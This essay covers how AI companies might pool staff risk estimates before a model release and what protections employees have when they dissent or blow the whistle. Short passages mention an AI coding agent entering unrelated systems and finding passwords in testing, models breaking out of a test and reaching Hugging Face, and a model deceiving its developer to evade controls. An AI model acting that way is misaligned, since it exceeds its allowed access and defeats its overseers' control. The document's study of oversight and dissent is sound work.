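The Delphi method is a common way to keep opinions independent at first while still letting people learn from one another. Participants answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again, sometimes for several rounds. In published comparisons, Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. They did better than a simple average of people's separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and tied in two. But they have not consistently done better than other structured methods, and the laboratory versions of Delphi often differ from the original technique.

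A nominal group, another such method, does include a discussion. As *Consensus methods for medical and health services research* describes it, participants first spend several minutes writing down their views. Each then contributes one idea in turn, the group discusses the ideas, and everyone ranks them privately. The group sees the combined ranking, discusses it and ranks again. A senior person can still argue for a view, but only after the others have written theirs down.

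*A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* compared nominal and Delphi groups' ratings of medical treatments. Discussion brought the nominal groups closer to consensus than the Delphi groups, but neither kind of group matched the research evidence noticeably better than the other. The Delphi groups were more reliable, scoring 0.88 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 and 0.65 for the nominal groups.

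For a release decision, Ruth, Owen and the other reviewers could each write down a probability and a reason, read everyone's reasons with the names removed, and then revise their probabilities privately. Everyone would take part in the second round, whereas Anthropic followed up only with the worried respondents in its survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

When judgments are anonymous, a reader can't give more weight to the one from the person who read the transcripts. A coordinator could hide names and job titles but attach a note to each judgment, such as "read all 600 logs" or "runs the live monitoring". In a small team, people may still guess who wrote what.

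The company should also decide in advance how to combine the estimates. The ordinary average of Ruth's 2% and Owen's 0.1% is 1.05%. Averaging on the logarithmic scale used for the voting weights gives 0.45%. With a limit of 1%, the model could be released under the second method but not the first, so someone who chose the method after seeing the estimates could determine the outcome.

### What companies learned from internal betting

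In a company prediction market, employees trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share pays $1 and sells for 70 cents, anyone who thinks the event is more than 70% likely expects to profit by buying it. The price therefore serves as a group forecast. Employees who are confident in their information can influence the price more by trading more, whatever their rank.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied the markets at three companies:

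| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Typical question | Will a project finish on time? | How many cars will sell next week? | What will happen to a commodity price? |
| Average squared error compared with the company's experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

Ford's result is impressive because its experts' official forecasts guided production, but a difference that large would appear by chance about 10% of the time. The experts at Google and Koch supplied their estimates to help set up the markets, and may have put less effort into them.

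Google's prediction markets were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. New employees tended to bet on a project's success, as did the people working on it and their friends. More experienced staff with relevant knowledge made money by betting against them, and the bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period studied. Ford's market did badly at predicting which new features focus groups would like. Features with mixed support among employees never reached the required level of interest, though the market had given them a reasonable chance of reaching it.

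At Google, one market changed an executive's behavior. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior leader for a new project, and employees kept betting that it would fail again. At a company-wide meeting, an executive joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". He then described changes to the plan, and Google made the hire that quarter. One success can't show that the market caused the hire, but employees had evidently found a way to tell an executive that they didn't believe his target.

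Other executives were less receptive. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or limited markets after the markets forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. The executives may have disliked a public measure of their performance, or they may already have known about the problems and wanted to protect morale. Google, though, later started a new internal market, according to Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021).

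### Why a market on AI danger would be harder to run

Prediction markets may never be able to settle bets on the most important questions. A market can pay out on next week's car sales, but not on whether a model is secretly pursuing its own aims if nobody can tell. Ford later ran markets on car features that paid according to the final market price instead of a focus group's verdict. Traders in such a market profit by guessing what other traders will think, so a false belief can sustain itself. An AI company that settled bets on a model's safety by asking its executives would create the same problem, because it would reward employees for predicting what the executives will say.

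Even a clear question about catastrophe gives traders in a prediction market poor incentives, since winnings are worth little to someone who expects a disaster. A company would have to ask about smaller events, such as whether outside testers will get past a model's safeguards within 30 days. In the markets at both Google and Koch, events priced below 20% happened slightly more often than the price implied, which is a reason to be cautious about using a market to show that a danger is very unlikely.

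Manipulation is another obstacle to accuracy, according to Abramowicz and Henderson's *Prediction Markets for Corporate Governance*. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that other traders can offset a biased trader's effect on prices, as experienced staff did at Google. That correction could be weaker at an AI company where most traders own shares. Google's prizes came to about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. With prizes that size, if an alarming price would delay a launch and cost Ruth $2,000 in share value, as in the earlier example, she would have far more to gain from a reassuring price than from an accurate one, and so would nearly everyone who might trade against her. The company could reduce this conflict by inviting outside forecasters with no shares, but it would have to show them confidential material.

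Secrecy limits who can take part in a prediction market. Google's markets were open to all employees, so it excluded some projects and the figures that mattered most to its share price. Koch instead chose 58 people with relevant knowledge, and 57 of them took part. An AI company could similarly invite staff who already have access to a model's test results. A few dozen informed people may be enough, though a small group is more likely to share blind spots.

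### Who answers for the decision?

If a committee of nine votes to release a model and it causes serious harm, each member can say that the others would have approved it anyway. If Owen signs the release, the board knows whom to question. That is a good reason for one person to decide, but that person doesn't have to estimate the risk alone. *Why a Group Needs a Leader* (Dessein, 2007) models a committee that makes proposals and debates them openly before a decision is made, either by a leader or by majority vote, and compares the two methods.

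A company could divide the work in the same way. The reviewers would produce a combined estimate of the risk, and Owen would decide whether that risk is acceptable. He would record his limit before he saw their figure and give his own estimate along with everyone else's. If the group's estimate was 6% and he released the model despite a recorded limit of 5%, he would have to explain in writing why he thought the group was wrong or why he had raised his limit.

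## What can employees do when they are overruled, and does it protect them?

An employee who thinks an AI company broke a safety rule can report it in several places with some legal protection, but one who thinks a permitted release is too dangerous has fewer options. OpenAI accepts that second kind of complaint but promises only to review it, Anthropic's reporting process is for breaches of its policy, and California law protects the complaint only if the feared harm is enormous.

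Ruth is in the second position. Owen had the authority to release her coding agent, read her note, accepted her 2% estimate and went ahead. If he had skipped a required approval, an investigator could confirm it by looking for the missing signature. Nobody can check in the same way whether 2% is too much. These are the main routes open to her, including a bill that Congress has been considering:

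| Route | "The company broke a rule" | "This permitted release is too dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance process | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's policy on raising concerns | Yes | Yes, but it leads to a review rather than an investigation |
| SB 53, California's AI safety law | Yes | Only for catastrophic dangers, and only from some employees |
| The European Union's AI Act | Yes | Only if the danger amounts to a breach |
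| The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Probably, if a safety control failed | No clear route |

### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

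The RSO interprets the policy and approves releases, so some complaints will be about the RSO. At least one board member must now receive these complaints directly, although that member can be part of management. Under an earlier version, such complaints went to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers at AI companies.

Ruth could use this process if the RSO had never approved her agent's release, but not to argue that 2% is too much, because the policy leaves that decision to the chief executive and the RSO. Anthropic also pays for a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the policy, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". To object to the decision itself, she has to rely on her comments on the next Risk Report, which the board receives.

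### OpenAI's separate route for safety concerns

In its October 2024 policy, OpenAI told staff to speak up if they suspected or observed misconduct (OpenAI, 2024). In January 2026 the company published a longer version, which AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. The new version separates AI safety concerns from misconduct (OpenAI, 2026). A safety concern can be any good-faith worry that a model could harm customers, other people or society, so Ruth's complaint qualifies.

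OpenAI wants staff to discuss such concerns with colleagues first. If that fails, Ruth can take her concern to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance then consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. It can also conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have already made.

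The review checks whether the right people decided with enough information. In Ruth's case they did, since Owen had the authority and had read her note, so Compliance could close the case without anyone reconsidering his 5% limit. The review is much more useful when a warning never reached the decision-maker intact. If a manager had lowered Ruth's estimate before Owen saw it, Compliance could find the change and send him the original.

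The two kinds of complaint also have different timetables. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises to tell the employee when the review has finished but sets no deadline. The policy classes noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern and intentional violations of AI policies as misconduct. An employee who reports that OpenAI unintentionally broke the framework may therefore get the review without a deadline.

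OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as a pattern of isolating someone who raised a concern. That addresses the fear of being labeled that Milliken and colleagues found among employees. But OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who has started to see Ruth as a complainer may honestly believe that her work has declined.

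Staff can also report to government authorities without telling OpenAI first. Outside evaluators and journalists are not government authorities, and the policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. OpenAI made a similar allegation against the researchers it dismissed in October 2026. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that revealing trade secrets remains forbidden, except in legally protected disclosures, partly because its technology affects national security.

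Anonymity may not protect Ruth much, whichever of these routes she uses. OpenAI says it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify anyone. But the people closest to the evidence are the easiest to identify from what they know. If only three people have read the four transcripts, a report that describes the transcripts has three possible authors.

### The agreements that silenced former OpenAI employees

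Until 2024, OpenAI employees could not freely criticize the company even after leaving. In May of that year, Vox reported that a non-disparagement agreement barred former staff from criticizing OpenAI for life, and that anyone who refused to sign it could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*).

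*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, credited the company for this but warned that people might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" (The Financial Gazette, *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*).

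These agreements were a particular problem for people with complaints like Ruth's. The law often protects people who report a crime to the authorities, whatever they have signed. But a former employee who says publicly that a lawful product is too dangerous is only criticizing the company, which the agreements prohibited.

Kokotajlo and Hilton were among the 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter that June. VentureBeat printed its four demands, which the companies have met only in part:

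| Demand in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No contracts or financial penalties that suppress criticism about risk | OpenAI said it would release former staff. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert organization | Both companies accept anonymous reports, some of which reach the board. Neither policy provides an anonymous route to independent experts |
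| Freedom to raise concerns publicly if trade secrets stay protected | Anthropic's promise on contracts supports this. OpenAI's policy protects reports to authorities but lists leaks of confidential information to the media as misconduct. Only its terms for the European Union describe any protection for going to the press |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other routes fail | OpenAI still forbids it, apart from disclosures that the law protects |

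As a compromise on the last demand, the signatories accepted that employees should use an anonymous process first, once a company had an adequate one. OpenAI could argue that its Integrity Line now meets that condition. The signatories could reply that it doesn't, because a team inside the company manages it and decides how far to escalate a safety concern.

### Who can report what under California's law

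California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some of AI developers' safety promises legally binding. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send quarterly summaries of their risk assessments and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Because these are legal duties, any employee who reports a breach has whistleblower protection, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

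The law also protects some reports of dangers that break no rule, but only from "covered employees". Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) defines these as people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, that causes death, injury or property damage
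- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls

Ruth is probably covered because testing models for danger is her job, but a product lead who comes across the same four transcripts probably isn't. This definition depends on job description rather than rank, so it could exclude some of the people closest to an incident.

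Ruth would also need reasonable grounds to think the danger catastrophic. Suppose she expects that if the agent causes serious harm, it will do so by breaking into one customer's network, at a cost of $30 million. A 2% chance of that may be a good reason to hold the agent back, but the harm is far below $1 billion, so this part of the law doesn't protect her. It might protect her if she reasonably believes that thousands of copies could break into networks at once and shut down hospitals.

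Companies under SB 53 must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously and internally. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must then update the person every month on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. This is a stronger promise of an answer than Ruth would get under OpenAI's own policy, but a month or a quarter is long compared with the two days between her note and the launch.

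She can go to the state attorney general instead. *SB 53* exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so a journalist could not obtain hers through a records request. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* notes that officials must be able to test whether a claim about a model is true and decide how to respond, and that the attorney general's office planned to hire an AI expert. One expert could probably check whether a company filed a required report on time, but judging Ruth's 2% would require access to her logs and the live monitoring.

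### European protection and the bill in Congress

From August 2, 2026, the AI Act extends the European Union's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. OpenAI's terms for its European staff also cover former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders, and they protect good-faith reports of possible breaches even when it is unclear how the law applies.

European law can also protect someone who goes to the press, which neither OpenAI's general policy nor SB 53 clearly does. The person must normally have reported the breach first and seen no appropriate action in time. They can go directly to the press if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

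Ruth would still have to connect her complaint to a breach. The AI Act helps her a little because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. She could argue that the company ignored her evidence and so failed to assess the risk properly. If the company considered the evidence and accepted the risk, her argument would be much weaker.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would suit her better. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It was still a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it, and does not appear to have become law since.

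The bill protects anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not the danger is illegal. Federal law has long used this standard to protect government employees, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts haven't required the danger to be catastrophic. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how bad it would be. Ruth's evidence is specific, but a company could argue that 2% isn't substantial. She could answer that it depends on what happens in those 2 cases out of 100. This is the same argument about risk tolerance that she had with Owen.

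Employees of private companies currently have no general federal protection for such warnings. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states other than New York protect only reports of illegal conduct. They give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's models might break out of a test and told the government. The models did break out and then reached Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee. The defense amendment would also cover contractors, who are easy to remove without a formal dismissal.

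### How much is a ban on retaliation worth?

A ban on retaliation helps only if the employee can prove that the company broke it. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like this, and that other employees notice.

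Suppose dismissal would cost Ruth $400,000, she puts the chance of it at 10% if she reports Owen's decision, and a court would award her the full amount if she proved retaliation:

expected loss = chance of dismissal × (1 − chance of proving retaliation) × cost of dismissal

With no protection, her expected loss is $40,000. The law would reduce that only to $30,000 if she could prove retaliation in one case out of four, and to $10,000 if she could prove it in three out of four. Rules about evidence therefore matter as much as the ban. Both the European directive and SB 53 help by requiring the employer to justify its action once the employee has shown certain basic facts. The law may also make dismissal less likely, because an executive who expects to explain it in court has a reason to be careful.

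A court can compensate her for lost pay more easily than for lost influence. If Owen stops inviting her to meetings, she keeps her salary and her shares, but her next warning will count for less.

### Auditors and safety teams under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

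The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to a timetable with the government. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
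| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | As a goal rather than a firm promise, have independent directors meet as a committee and check whether the company is complying |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Some of the measures repeat what the companies were already doing.

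An auditor who checks whether controls work may have nothing to report about Ruth's agent, because it passed through every control and Owen approved it. The published commitments don't mention a right for employees to approach the auditor or protection for those who do. If a company tells its staff they may speak freely to the auditor, Ruth can at least show her transcripts to someone outside the chain of command without breaking confidentiality rules.

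The internal standards due in January could help Ruth more, depending on how precisely the companies write them. Suppose a standard allows an agent to enter an unrelated system in no more than 1 in 1,000 trials. Ruth's agent did so in 4 of 600, nearly seven times that rate, so she would be reporting a breach, which the auditor, the board committee and perhaps legal authorities could check against the standard. If the standard requires only "appropriate controls on credential use", she will have to argue with Owen again. Employees who want protection when they disagree therefore have a strong reason to want numerical limits that the company sets before it tests a model.

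### How three government agencies handle dissent

Some US agencies have procedures for employees who think a decision was permitted but wrong. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, can file a differing professional opinion. A small panel reviews it, with one member chosen from names the employee suggested. A senior official then decides, and the employee can appeal.

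Michael Peck, the NRC's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this process in 2013. He argued that the plant should stop operating until its owner proved that important equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. Over more than a year, the agency rejected his opinion and then his appeal, and the plant kept running. Peck did get a technical answer from people who had not made the original decision. Other employees who used the process have told the agency they thought it hurt their careers.

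After the Columbia accident, NASA gave its engineering and safety officials a line of authority separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. When a project's managers make a decision, a team member can agree, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts and their positions and take them to the next level of management, and the dispute can go as high as NASA's administrator.

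In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because insulating foam might break off and damage it. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They put their objections in writing but accepted his decision, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, though that doesn't show they were wrong about the foam. Their written objections made clear that they were more worried about losing the shuttle than about losing the crew, so Griffin knew which risk he was accepting.

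The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, comes closest to what Ruth needs because it exists for disagreements about policy. Diplomats can send a message to the secretary of state's policy planning staff, which normally has to give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The disputed decision stays in force in the meantime. The department's rules forbid retaliation.

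Dissenters have rarely won quickly, and some have been punished. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, sent a dissent by 20 officials against US silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The policy didn't change, and the State Department recalled him. In 2017 about 1,000 officials signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go". In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse, which it did the following month. These cases are famous, so they have the same bias as the published warnings from AI companies and can't show how often dissent succeeds or is punished.

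Dissenters sometimes want their organization to take more risk. In 2016, 51 diplomats used the US State Department's Dissent Channel to urge military strikes against the Syrian government, a riskier policy than the one they opposed. An AI company's dissent channel would likewise have to accept objections from an engineer who thinks Owen is wrong to hold back a useful model.

An NRC-style panel would suit a dispute about Ruth's risk estimate, since experts can examine how she got from four transcripts to 2%. But her dispute with Owen is about how much risk to accept, so she has to take it to someone with the authority to overrule him, such as the chief executive or a board committee.

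### The case against strong dissent rights

Dissent can leak to newspapers, as the memos on Syria and the travel ban both did. A leaked account of how Ruth's agent finds passwords could help attackers as well as rivals. Executives may respond to leaks by showing the evidence to fewer people, which would leave fewer employees able to notice the next problem. These risks are a good reason for secure channels and limits on what people can publish, but not for stopping Ruth from writing to the board, since it can already see the company's secrets.

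Delay is a bigger problem if an objection stops a release. In the earlier example, ten testers each wrongly object to 5% of safe models, so about 40% of safe models would face an objection. If an objection led to a ten-day review before launch, safe models would wait four days on average. A company can avoid this delay by letting the release continue during the review, as the State Department does with its policies, but then the answer may come after the harm has happened. A reasonable compromise would be to delay the release briefly when an objection describes a severe, specific danger, and to answer all other objections in writing later.

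Strong rights can also make it less clear who is responsible. If a panel rejects Ruth's objection and the agent then does serious harm, Owen can say that independent experts cleared the release. NASA avoided this in 2006 because Griffin announced the decision as his own. Employees may also use objections for other reasons, such as winning an argument over resources or making a justified dismissal look like retaliation. OpenAI withholds protection from people who knowingly raise false concerns, but it is hard to prove that someone doesn't believe their own estimate of a risk.

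Weak dissent rights can also help an organization absorb criticism without acting on it. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1968 that officials had tamed critics of the Vietnam War by giving them an accepted role. The critics felt they had done their duty by objecting, and their colleagues felt they had been fair by listening. An AI company could do the same with a reporting line if it thanked employees for their concerns but never changed a decision in response.

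Outsiders could detect some of this if each company published how many safety objections it received in a year, how many it answered and how many changed a decision. It could also report what share of the people who objected under their own names were still there two years later, compared with colleagues of the same rank. If 70% of the objectors had stayed and 85% of their colleagues had, the board would have good reason to ask the objectors who left why they did. The gap wouldn't prove retaliation, since people who think their employer is reckless have their own reasons to leave.
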